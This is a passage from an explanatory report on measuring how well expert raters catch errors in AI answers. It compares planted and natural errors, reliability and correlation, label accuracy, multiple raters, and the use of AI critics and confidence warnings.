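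The estimate can be distorted more when planted and natural errors differ in their mix of types. Suppose an auditor plants ten wrong doses, of which doctors catch eight, and ten omissions, of which they catch two. The doctors also catch four natural wrong doses and six natural omissions. Pooling the two types gives an estimate of 10 × 20 / 10 = 20 natural errors. Estimating each type separately gives 5 wrong doses and 30 omissions, or 35 in total. The separate estimates are better because most of the natural errors are omissions, which the doctors usually miss.

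Sorting errors by type doesn't entirely remove the problem. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested the method's assumptions on 17 Pascal programs written independently to do the same job. The researchers made 408 altered programs, each with one seeded error, and measured how hard each error was to find by the average time before the program failed. Errors of the same type were not equally hard to find. Some seeded errors and some natural errors were extremely hard to find, which the researchers took as support for the assumption that the two kinds are about equally difficult. This is weak support, because two groups of errors can cover the same range and still have different averages.

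A few of the seeded errors also corrected a natural one. The same could happen in prose if an auditor replaces a sentence that was already wrong, which is another reason to clear the source texts of errors first.

### OpenAI's inserted and natural bugs

McAleese and colleagues made the most direct comparison of planted and natural errors in AI output. The inserted bugs were more severe than ChatGPT's natural ones and harder to spot. They measured difficulty by how often a programmer's review included every clear and severe problem, which happened more often with the natural bugs. Taken at face value, this means that an audit with planted bugs understates how well programmers do on natural ones.

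An earlier rater had already caught every natural bug in the comparison. A bug that one person has caught is likely to be one that others can catch, so this set leaves out most of the difficult natural bugs.

A made-up example shows how strong this selection can be. Imagine 100 natural bugs, 50 easy and 50 hard. Any reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each easy bug and a 10% chance of catching each hard one. The first reviewer catches 40 easy bugs and 5 hard ones, or 45% of the total. A second reviewer who sees only those 45 bugs will catch about 72% of them, because nearly all are easy. If reviewers catch 60% of planted bugs, the planted bugs would look harder than the natural ones when compared with that 72%, although they are easier than natural bugs as a whole, of which reviewers catch 45%.

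OpenAI selected one set for bugs that a person had caught and the other for bugs that a model had missed, so comparing them gives little evidence about whether planted bugs are generally harder than natural ones. McAleese and colleagues list the difference between the two sets as a key limitation, and suggest training models to insert errors more like those models actually make.

The gap between humans and AI also depended on whether the bugs were inserted or natural. On inserted bugs, people who compared reviews without knowing who had written them preferred the AI critic's to the human's more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's about 63% of the time. Preferences also reflect style and general usefulness, so these are not detection rates. Still, one group's lead over another may be considerably larger or smaller on natural errors than on planted ones.

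### Software faults written by people and by rule

Software researchers have had the same worry for decades, because they often test their methods on planted faults. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared real faults with two kinds of artificial ones. A program generated some by applying fixed rules, such as swapping one operator for another, changing a constant, reversing a condition or deleting a statement. Engineers wrote the others by hand and tried to make them realistic.

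The real faults were 38 mistakes in a program developed at the European Space Agency. The researchers drew 5,000 random sets of 100 test cases. On average, each set exposed 77% of the real faults and 75% of those generated by rules.

In the seven smaller programs with hand-written faults, the average set of tests exposed 90% to 99% of the rule-made faults, depending on the program, but only 63% to 93% of the hand-written ones. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the hand-written faults were probably harder to detect than real ones, and that researchers who rely on hand-written faults will underestimate how well a testing method works.

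The hand-written faults were hard partly because their creators had discarded easy ones. They rejected about 38% of the faults that developers suggested because too many test cases exposed them, and another 18% for being too difficult. OpenAI's programmers did something similar when they replaced bugs that the critic spotted. An auditor who wants a realistic rate should therefore keep the easy errors, or at least record how many there were.

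The near-perfect match for the rule-made faults comes from a single program, and the 38 real faults were again ones that somebody had found during testing or use. Running test cases also differs greatly from reading, because a test exposes any fault that changes the output, however odd the altered line looks, while a reader may notice the odd line and never work out what it does. The result gives some support to using fixed rules to get the difficulty about right, but it doesn't show that doctors would catch rule-made and natural errors in medical answers equally often.

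### Natural errors that readers and reviewers missed

Studies that use only natural errors can't test either claim, but they suggest that the low detection rates in planted-error audits aren't an artefact of planting.

*Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) used a published report on stem cell treatment for heart failure that contained 39 known discrepancies, defined as pairs of statements or results that cannot both be true. One table gave 18.1% of a group of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the group. Another gave the change from 1,546 to 1,539 as −29.3, when the difference is −7. Some patients were listed as dead or withdrawn in one part of the report but as attending later check-ups in another.

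The researchers asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures. Out of 10,140 possible detections (260 readers times 39 discrepancies), the readers made 474, or 4.7%. Most readers (62%) found none. Even the most frequently noticed discrepancy was missed by 82% of readers, and nobody noticed that the report implied a patient had a score of −24.8 on a heart failure scale that has no negative values.

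This rate is lower than the 8% to 33% of planted errors that peer reviewers caught in the medical journal trials, but the two are hard to compare. The readers were volunteers approached at conferences and workplaces. Half were medical students, and the median time spent was 20 minutes. Among readers who had published research and spent at least the median time, the rate was 11.5%. Many readers also did something other than the task, such as looking for the trial's conclusions or comparing the treatment groups, and only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the report's first two tables.

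The report was also atypical, because Cole and colleagues chose it for its many discrepancies. Such discrepancies can be a useful warning. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* found that they were significantly more common in papers that journals later retracted, although many unretracted papers also contained some.

Reviewers for real journals miss natural faults too. In *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials*, Hopewell, Collins and colleagues (2014) examined 93 trial reports from journals that publish every version of a manuscript and its reviews. Pairs of researchers checked the first and last versions against a standard checklist for trial reports. In 35 of the 93, neither version described how the trial's investigators had generated the random sequence that assigned patients to treatments.

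The published counts allow a rough estimate of how many gaps closed during review:

| Missing information | Missing from both versions | Added during review | Share of gaps closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the random sequence was generated | 35 | 11 | 24% |
| How the sequence was concealed | 50 | 9 | 15% |
| Whether the trial was blinded | 46 | 11 | 19% |

These shares resemble the planted-error results, but they aren't detection rates. In 16 instances, authors left the manuscript unchanged after a reviewer commented on its methods, so reviewers noticed more than the final versions show. Editors, whose comments were usually unpublished, may have requested some of the additions. The sample also contains only accepted papers, so it excludes any gap that a reviewer caught and that led the journal to reject the paper.

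A later pair of trials had the same difficulty. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* reports that asking reviewers to check for such items did not substantially improve the published articles. The researchers could not yet say whether reviewers had ignored the request or had pointed out gaps that authors then failed to fill. Measuring what reviewers catch therefore requires reading their reviews.

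### Natural errors that annotators missed

People who label AI training and test data also miss natural errors. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) re-examined 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled as consistent with their source documents. An AI model proposed possible errors, and the researchers checked each one. They found at least one inconsistency in 128 of the 500 summaries (26%).

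The true share may be higher. The researchers dropped summaries when they couldn't decide whether a proposed error was real, and their totals imply that they dropped 88 of the 500 for that reason. If all 88 were faulty, the share would be 43%, and neither figure includes errors that both the model and the researchers missed. But some of the inconsistencies are trivial. Under the researchers' rules, adding a footballer's first name is an error if the source gives only his surname, and an annotator could reasonably have let that pass.

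Across the whole collection, the number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, so the earlier list contained at most 76% of the errors. If an auditor had used that list as the answer key, a rater who found all 2,131 would have had 504 correct findings counted as false alarms. If the auditor had used the 500 "consistent" summaries as clean controls, a rater who flagged exactly the 128 that were faulty would have had a false alarm rate of 26%.

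A study that compares planted and natural errors therefore needs a much more complete list of the natural ones. Without it, researchers will confuse errors that raters miss with errors missing from the answer key.

### How short tests hide a link

The second claim, that the same raters do well on both kinds of error, has even less evidence. The programmers who reviewed OpenAI's inserted and natural bugs came from one pool, but McAleese and colleagues report only group results, so readers can't check whether the programmers who were best at catching inserted bugs were also best at catching natural ones.

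Results from CriticGPT, an AI critic, give some reason to doubt that catching planted errors predicts catching natural ones. One version missed inserted bugs much less often than ChatGPT did, but its reviews of natural bugs could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. The researchers had trained it mostly on inserted bugs, and it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among them. They also mention that this version was more cautious in general and was trained with less computing power. People may adapt in a similar way if an employer audits them repeatedly with the same types of error and tells them how they did.

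A study of human raters could easily miss a real link, because each rater's score is partly luck. Psychologists describe this with a test's reliability, which is the correlation between the scores that the same people would get on two equivalent versions of the test. It is 1 if luck plays no part and 0 if the scores are all luck. The correlation that a study observes is smaller than the true one:

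observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose the true correlation between skill at catching planted errors and skill at catching natural errors is 0.8, which is strong. If the planted-error test has a reliability of 0.5 and the natural-error test 0.4, the observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √0.2, or 0.36. A reader who took that figure at face value would conclude that an audit is a poor predictor of who catches natural errors.

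The study may not establish even that much. With 30 raters, an observed correlation of 0.36 has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.64. With 100 raters, the interval is about 0.18 to 0.52. Dividing by √0.2 corrects for the unreliable tests but also widens the interval, so even with 100 raters the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.

Longer tests for each rater help more than extra raters. To raise both reliabilities to 0.8, the study would need about four times as many planted errors per rater and six times as many natural ones. The observed correlation would then be about 0.64, and with 100 raters the interval for the corrected correlation would run from about 0.63 to 0.93.

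Differences in how readily raters flag errors can also inflate the correlation. Raters who object to almost everything will catch more planted and natural errors than raters who approve almost everything, so the two detection rates would correlate even if nobody could tell a faulty text from a sound one. The study therefore has to include error-free controls and separate raters' ability to detect errors from their readiness to flag them, as an ordinary audit does.

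### What airport screening adds

Airports have collected far more data on how often people catch planted items than any profession that rates texts. Many airports project fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images and require screeners who miss too many to retrain before they return to work. This policy assumes that people who miss projected weapons also miss real ones. The thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* describes the reliability and validity of scores based on projected weapons as "still poorly researched and not confirmed".

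Researchers have since tried to fill part of this gap with four years of data from a European airport, covering about 1.2 million projected threats and 728 screeners. For 474 screeners, they also had results from covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners' scores on the projected threats predicted their covert test results.

This is the best available evidence for the second claim, but it is indirect. A covert test is also a planted error, although it uses a real object in the bag instead of an edited image. There were only 1,184 covert tests, or about two and a half per screener, so luck must have had a large effect on each person's result. That would weaken the measured link, so the true link may be stronger than it looks. But finding a knife in an X-ray image is a narrower skill than judging a medical answer, where a rater may be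 excellent at catching wrong doses and poor at noticing omissions.

In the airport data, individual screeners' scores reached a reliability of 0.7 after about 100 projected threats each, provided the threats were hard enough that screeners missed more than one in ten. Reliability rose with the number of threats as a standard formula predicts, and that formula gives a reliability of only about 0.32 for 20 threats. If raters of text vary in the same way, an audit with 20 planted errors per doctor can estimate the group's detection rate but is nearly useless for ranking the doctors.

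*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* likewise recommends pooling a large amount of data for each screener, and using many projected items that represent the prohibited items screeners are meant to find. The projected items should also look real. An ethnographer who observed and interviewed screeners found that they recognised some projected images because these looked artificial. A screener who has learned to spot artificial images will score well but may be no better at finding weapons.

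Monichetti and Snyder's *Test and Evaluation Plan* (2000), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes a laboratory test that would compare how well screeners do on images of real threats and on images of fictional ones. An audit of expert raters needs the same comparison between natural and planted errors.

### A study that would settle it

The hardest part is finding natural errors without relying on the people being tested, but some fields have a mechanical check. In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues collected pairs of AI-written solutions to difficult programming problems, one that passed the problem's automatic tests and one that failed. Programmers had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code, and they did worse as the problems got harder. The answer key came from the tests, so it could include bugs that no person had noticed, and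 the selection effect in OpenAI's main comparison could not arise.

Law has a partial equivalent in checking citations against a database. Medicine rarely has such a clear check. One solution is to choose tasks where people can agree on what is wrong. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* that artificial mistakes cannot test error detection in realistic settings. They designed three tasks that AI models often got wrong but that people could check objectively. Fourteen expert annotators spent 90 hours labelling 900 answers.

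That is only about six minutes per answer, but Kamoi and colleagues kept the checking quick by avoiding tasks that require expert knowledge. An audit of doctors can't avoid such tasks, so it would need a panel of specialists who take no further part in the study and who check every claim in every answer against references, with no time limit. The panel should search all the answers equally hard, including those that look fine. It could also use an AI model to suggest possible errors, as Peisakhovsky and colleagues did, and then judge each suggestion itself.

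Having two panels work separately would let us estimate how many errors the search had missed. Software engineers have used the seeding formula this way, treating the errors one person finds as if they were planted. If one panel finds 30 errors, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 12 = 50. Together the panels have found 38, so they have missed about 12. The real number is probably higher, because both panels will tend to find the same easy errors.

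Raters may catch genuine errors that neither panel saw. Readers in the study by Cole and colleagues found two discrepancies that the researchers had missed in their long analysis. Adding such errors to the answer key makes it more complete, but the key then again includes errors selected because a rater caught them. Researchers should report results both with and without these errors.

Next, an auditor would plant errors in other answers from the same AI system, matching the natural errors in type and severity and keeping even those that turn out to be easy to catch. Some of the planted errors could be natural errors moved from one answer to another. If raters caught these more often than the same errors in their original place, something about the editing would be making them easier to spot. Every rater would get a mixture of answers with planted errors, answers with natural errors and error-free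 controls, without knowing which was which, all in the same format and under the same deadline.

The analysis extends the model for a single group of raters. For rater i and error j, the probability p of a catch follows:

planted errors: log[p / (1 − p)] = m + a(i) + v(j)

natural errors: log[p / (1 − p)] = m + h + b(i) + v(j)

Here a(i) is how good rater i is at catching planted errors, b(i) is how good she is at catching natural ones, and v(j) is how easy error j is to catch. The answer to the first question depends on h. If h is close to zero, raters catch both kinds about equally often, and if it is well below zero, audits overstate how many natural errors raters catch. The answer to the second question is the correlation between a and b across raters. The model estimates this correlation from individual responses, so it already allows for the luck in each rater's score. Including the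 clean controls would add a third term for how readily each rater flags a sound text.

The first question takes much less work to answer than the second. Forty doctors could each judge 20 planted errors, 20 natural errors and 40 clean answers, with the errors drawn from pools of 200 of each kind. At five minutes per answer, this would take about 270 hours in total. The study would estimate the difference between the two detection rates to within about 6 percentage points, if responses to the same error have a correlation of 0.2 and doctors differ little in which kind they find harder.

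Answering the second question would require giving each doctor about 100 planted errors and 100 natural ones. With 200 clean answers each as well, 100 doctors would spend more than 3,300 hours in total. If the true correlation were 0.8 and both tests were as reliable as the airport's, the study would narrow it to a range of about 0.58 to 0.97. A company that already employs doctors to rate answers could spread the work over a year of their normal rating, so most of the cost would be the panels' time.

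## Using audit results to judge and improve expert labels

A developer who buys expert ratings mostly wants to know how many of the labels are right. Under a few assumptions, the developer can calculate this from the raters' detection rate.

### From detection rate to label accuracy

Suppose a rater compares the original warfarin answer with the altered copy that recommends ibuprofen. She catches the error with probability d and then prefers the original. If she misses it, the two answers look equally good and she guesses. She therefore picks the original with probability

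d + (1 − d)/2 = (1 + d)/2

A rater who catches 30% of errors gets 65% of labels right, and one who catches 60% gets 80% right. A rater who never catches an error still gets half of the labels right, so 65% is only 15 percentage points better than guessing.

Here d must be the share of errors that change her choice. If she notices the ibuprofen but still prefers that answer for its tone, the label is wrong. A rate measured on single answers may also underestimate d when she compares two near-identical copies, because she can look straight at the one sentence that differs.

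The formula leaves out false alarms. These cancel when the two answers are near-identical copies, because any correct passage the expert objects to appears in both. But most preference labels compare two separately written answers, and a mistaken objection to the sound one can lead her to prefer the flawed one. If she raises a false alarm on the sound answer with probability f, and guesses when she objects to both answers or neither, the share of correct labels is (1 + d − f)/2. If d is 30% and f is 10%, 60% of her labels are correct.

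Assuming that she guesses at random when she misses the error is also too generous if the flawed answer reads better. Let g be the probability that she picks the sound answer after missing the error. The share of correct labels is then d + (1 − d) × g. If she catches 30% of the errors (d = 0.3) and the flawed answer is so much warmer that g is only 20%, she labels 44% of the pairs correctly, which is below the 50% expected from chance.

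The drop from 65% to 44% is especially important because it crosses 50%. A reward model trained on many labels should still learn to score sound answers higher, though only slightly, when 65% of the labels favour them. At 44%, it learns to score flawed answers higher, and adding more labels of the same kind only reinforces this error.

A similar problem arises when developers use expert labels for evaluation. An AI judge that always picked the sound answer would agree with 44% of this rater's labels, and one that always picked the warmer answer would agree with 56%, so a developer who chose the judge with the higher agreement would choose the worse one.

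### What extra raters add

Adding raters helps to the extent that they miss different errors. The table assumes that each rater catches 30% of errors, guesses after a miss and raises no false alarms.

| | One rater | Three raters who miss errors independently | Three raters who miss the same errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that at least one rater flags | 30% | 66% | 30% |
| Correct labels by majority vote | 65% | 72% | 65% |
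| Correct labels if one flag settles the choice | 65% | 83% | 65% |

Majority voting discards many of the errors that independent raters find, because two raters who guessed can outvote the one who saw the error. When the flawed answer reads better, voting makes the labels worse than a single rater's. Three independent raters who are each right 44% of the time produce a correct majority 41% of the time. If one rater's flag were enough to decide the label, 69% of the labels would be correct. Someone has to check the flags first, though, because if three raters each raise false alarms on 10% of sound answers, at least one of them will flag 27% of those answers.

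Real raters fall between the last two columns. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers judged whether 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models were accurate. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among an average of 5.5 workers was right 80.6% of the time. A majority vote among five workers with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 90% of the time if they had erred independently. The workers evidently often misjudged the same sentences, although some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the answer key, which also came from human raters.

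Scientists who review papers seem to overlap less, at least in what they write down. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. A second human reviewer raised only about 26% of the criticisms the first had raised. This suggests that a second reviewer adds a good deal, but it doesn't show that two reviewers would miss different serious errors, because many criticisms are matters of judgment.

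A second AI reviewer probably adds less than a second human reviewer. Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another, and found that about 21% of the pairs from two AI systems made the same point, compared with 3% of the pairs from two humans. Part of the gap is because the AI systems could list at most five criticisms while the humans averaged nearly nine, and longer lists contain more pairs that can't match. Even so, a developer who adds a second AI reviewer should not treat its agreement with the first as independent confirmation.

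### Decisions an audit can inform

Every decision about ordinary ratings depends on an assumption about natural errors, and nobody has properly tested how well results on planted errors apply to natural ones.

| Decision | Audit result that supports it | What it assumes about natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Drop raters or give them less weight | Some raters are clearly worse at telling flawed answers from sound ones | The same raters are worse at catching natural errors |
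| Send some answers to specialists | Specialists catch more errors of one type without more false alarms | Natural errors of that type take the same knowledge, and the topic of an answer shows that they are likely |
| Require lookups | Raters catch many more errors with the source open in front of them | The sources would expose the natural errors too |
| Add a second review | Second raters catch errors that the first raters missed | Two raters also miss different natural errors |

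Weighting raters' votes needs the most data. If raters err independently and a rater is right with probability p, the best weight for her vote is log[p / (1 − p)]. A doctor who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39 and should outvote two colleagues who are each right 65% of the time, since their weights add up to 1.24.

But suppose the 80% comes from only 20 pairs, and that a score on 20 pairs is about as reliable for doctors as a score on 20 projected weapons is for airport screeners (0.32). If the group's average is 65%, the best estimate of her long-run accuracy is 65 + 0.32 × 15, or about 70%. Her weight falls to 0.85, and the two colleagues should outvote her. Dropping a rater for a bad score on 20 pairs is just as risky as giving her extra weight for a good one.

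Specialists are only useful if the developer can tell which answers to send them. Because nobody knows what type of error an answer contains until someone finds it, the developer has to sort answers by subject, for instance by sending every answer that names a drug to a pharmacist. An audit of this arrangement should include answers that the sorting rule is likely to misdirect, such as one that recommends a herbal remedy to a patient on warfarin without naming the drug.

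Required lookups suit raters who miss errors because they don't check, but do little about omissions.

### Answers that a first rater called flawless

A second review costs about as much as the first, so a developer needs to know how many errors the first one left. If a share π of answers contain a serious error, the share of approved answers that contain one is

π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

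Suppose 10% of answers contain an error, and a rater detects 30% of those errors but also flags 10% of the sound answers. Then 8% of the answers the rater approves still contain an error, only slightly less than the original 10%. If the rater detected 90% of the errors, the share would be 1.2%.

When OpenAI checked answers rated "flawless", a second unaided rater marked down 6% of them. If second raters caught 30% of the serious errors that the first had missed, and raised no false alarms, about 20% of the "flawless" answers contained a serious error. If they did raise false alarms, the share would be lower.

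McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT over a large part of the ChatGPT training data with that rating, and it found hundreds of errors. Most of the tasks did not involve code, although CriticGPT had trained mainly on code. When the researchers prioritized answers whose criticisms received high scores from CriticGPT's reward model, reviewers found real problems more often and saw fewer invented ones.

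Reviewers confirmed a serious problem in 24% of the answers that the critic had flagged. How many of these problems were real depends on how often reviewers accept false criticisms. If they accept every true criticism and 15% of false ones, a 24% confirmation rate means that only about 11% of the flagged answers had a serious problem. An auditor can measure how often reviewers accept false criticisms by attaching some to clean controls and counting how many the reviewers confirm.

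AI critics can still make second reviews more efficient. *ACT as Human* (2025) used them to choose which AI-written labels people should recheck. In a set of about 50,000 images, the best critic sent 2,692 correct labels for rechecking, compared with 4,866 under random selection. Both methods selected the same number of labels, so the critic's selection included about 2,200 more wrong ones. Critics may help less with medical advice, which is much harder to check than an image label.

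### Warnings about doubtful advice

In the 2026 trial with 72 physicians, those who saw warnings beside ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who did not. The warnings were more specific than a reminder to check.

According to the registry entry for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a coloured light beside each recommendation showed the average confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Red meant their average confidence was below ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, orange meant it was above that accuracy but below 100%, and green meant it was 100%.

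The score covers all six cases, but only three of the recommendations contained planted errors. If the warnings made no difference where the recommendation was sound, they raised scores by about 15 points where it was flawed. The overall gain was about half the size of the drop in physicians' scores caused by flawed advice in the team's earlier trial, though that trial used different physicians and an older model.

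The gain may not carry over to natural errors. The mistakes in ChatGPT's recommendations were planted, so GPT-5.1 and the other two models had a fair chance of detecting them. GPT-5.1 is more likely to be confident in a mistake of its own, and the other models may make the same one. The light could then reassure the physician about the errors she most needs to catch.

Simply telling raters to check an AI judge's scores may do little. Dong and colleagues told all their raters that the judge could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, not copy them. The raters still caught only 44% of the planted scores. Because every rater received the instruction, the study can't show whether it helped.

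### Reviewers with an AI critic

An AI critic gives the rater more information than a coloured light because it points to a possible mistake and explains it. In OpenAI's 2024 experiment, contractors opened a review form that CriticGPT had already filled with comments. They often deleted these comments or kept them unchanged, and less often added their own.

Contractors with the critic wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors without it, and OpenAI reports that another contractor preferred the assisted reviews more than 60% of the time. The assisted reviews contained fewer invented problems than the critic's own reviews, but more than those of contractors working alone. They were no more comprehensive than the critic's own, so the contractors mainly helped by removing invented problems.

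Some of the gain might be possible without AI. McAleese and colleagues think unaided contractors did worse than the models mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and less because they lacked knowledge or the bugs were hard. Asking for longer reviews would be a cheap alternative to test. The researchers also didn't test whether better reviews lead to a better model after training, because that experiment was too expensive.

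Newer AI critics make fewer false claims than one might fear, at least about scientific papers. In a study by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from human reviewers and three AI systems.

| Reviewer | Criticisms judged correct | Criticisms judged correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated human for each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
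| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The limit of five criticisms may have helped the AI systems in the last column, because they had to leave out minor points that the human reviewers could include. The scientists' verdicts are also uncertain. When two scientists judged the same criticism, they disagreed about its correctness 14% of the time, about as often as the scientists judged GPT-5.2 to be wrong. The study measured how good the criticisms were, not how many of a paper's errors the AI systems found.

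### Whether experts accept false claims

On these figures, about one in six AI criticisms is wrong or unclear, so it matters whether raters can spot them. The raters in the study by Dong and colleagues rejected 51% of the planted scores that were too high but only 40% of those that were too low. False criticism may be harder to dismiss than false praise, since a rater who can't see the alleged flaw may assume that she overlooked it. But only 9 planted scores were too high and 17 too low, so the difference could also be due to chance. Raters caught large errors more often, rejecting 29% of the scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

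How the AI presents its findings also affects accuracy. Jain and colleagues tested several versions of an AI fact-checker on the 280 sentences it was least certain about. Workers who saw its verdict, reasoning and evidence were more accurate than unaided workers when the verdict was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Workers who saw only search results and quotations were more accurate than unaided workers when the hidden verdict was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%) and no less accurate when it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). A developer could similarly show a doctor the passage on ibuprofen from a drug reference without adding that the answer is unsafe.

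Raters' own impressions are a poor way to choose among such designs. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for checking the work of AI agents. With it, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

An audit of raters assisted by a critic should therefore measure their responses to the critic's true and false claims separately. Suppose a critic identifies the error in 70% of flawed answers and claims a nonexistent error in 20% of sound ones. A rater accepts 90% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones. When the critic claims no error, she performs as she would alone, catching 30% of errors and raising false alarms on 10% of sound answers. With the critic, her detection rate rises from 30% to 72% and her false alarm rate from 10% to 16%, so d' doubles from about 0.8 to 1.6. If she accepted every false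 claim, her false alarm rate would be 28%.

### When raters learn the test

Repeated audits can raise the detection rate without improving the labels. If most planted errors are wrong doses and none are omissions, raters who see their results after each round will learn to check doses first. They may then spend less time on everything else and miss more omissions. Paying raters for each planted error they catch would strengthen this habit and, without error-free controls, would also reward them for flagging everything.

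A developer can test whether raters are getting better at finding errors in general by keeping some types of error out of all feedback and training. Suppose the detection rate for familiar types rises from 40% to 75% over a year, while the rate for the reserved types rises from 40% to 45%. Raters have become only slightly better at finding errors in general. If the rate for the reserved types instead rises to 70%, the improvement is probably broader, though it may still not extend to natural errors.

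Raters will also recognise an error they have seen before, so the auditor should retire each error after they have seen it. New errors should come from several writers, because raters can learn a writer's habits as well as a type of mistake. A developer that trains its raters should wait some months before judging the effect, since the advantage of trained reviewers at the *BMJ* had shrunk by the third paper.

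Practice can also bring real improvement, and this changes which remedies are worth keeping. In a later round of the study by Jain and colleagues, workers from the same pool judged 82.7% of sentences correctly without help, up from 75.1%. Few can have seen the same sentence twice, since each rated only a few dozen of the 1,918, but some of the gain may have come from better workers being more likely to return. By then the search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning with its verdict and confidence made the workers less accurate. A developer that adopted the AI assistant after the first round would have needed a second audit to discover that it was now lowering accuracy.
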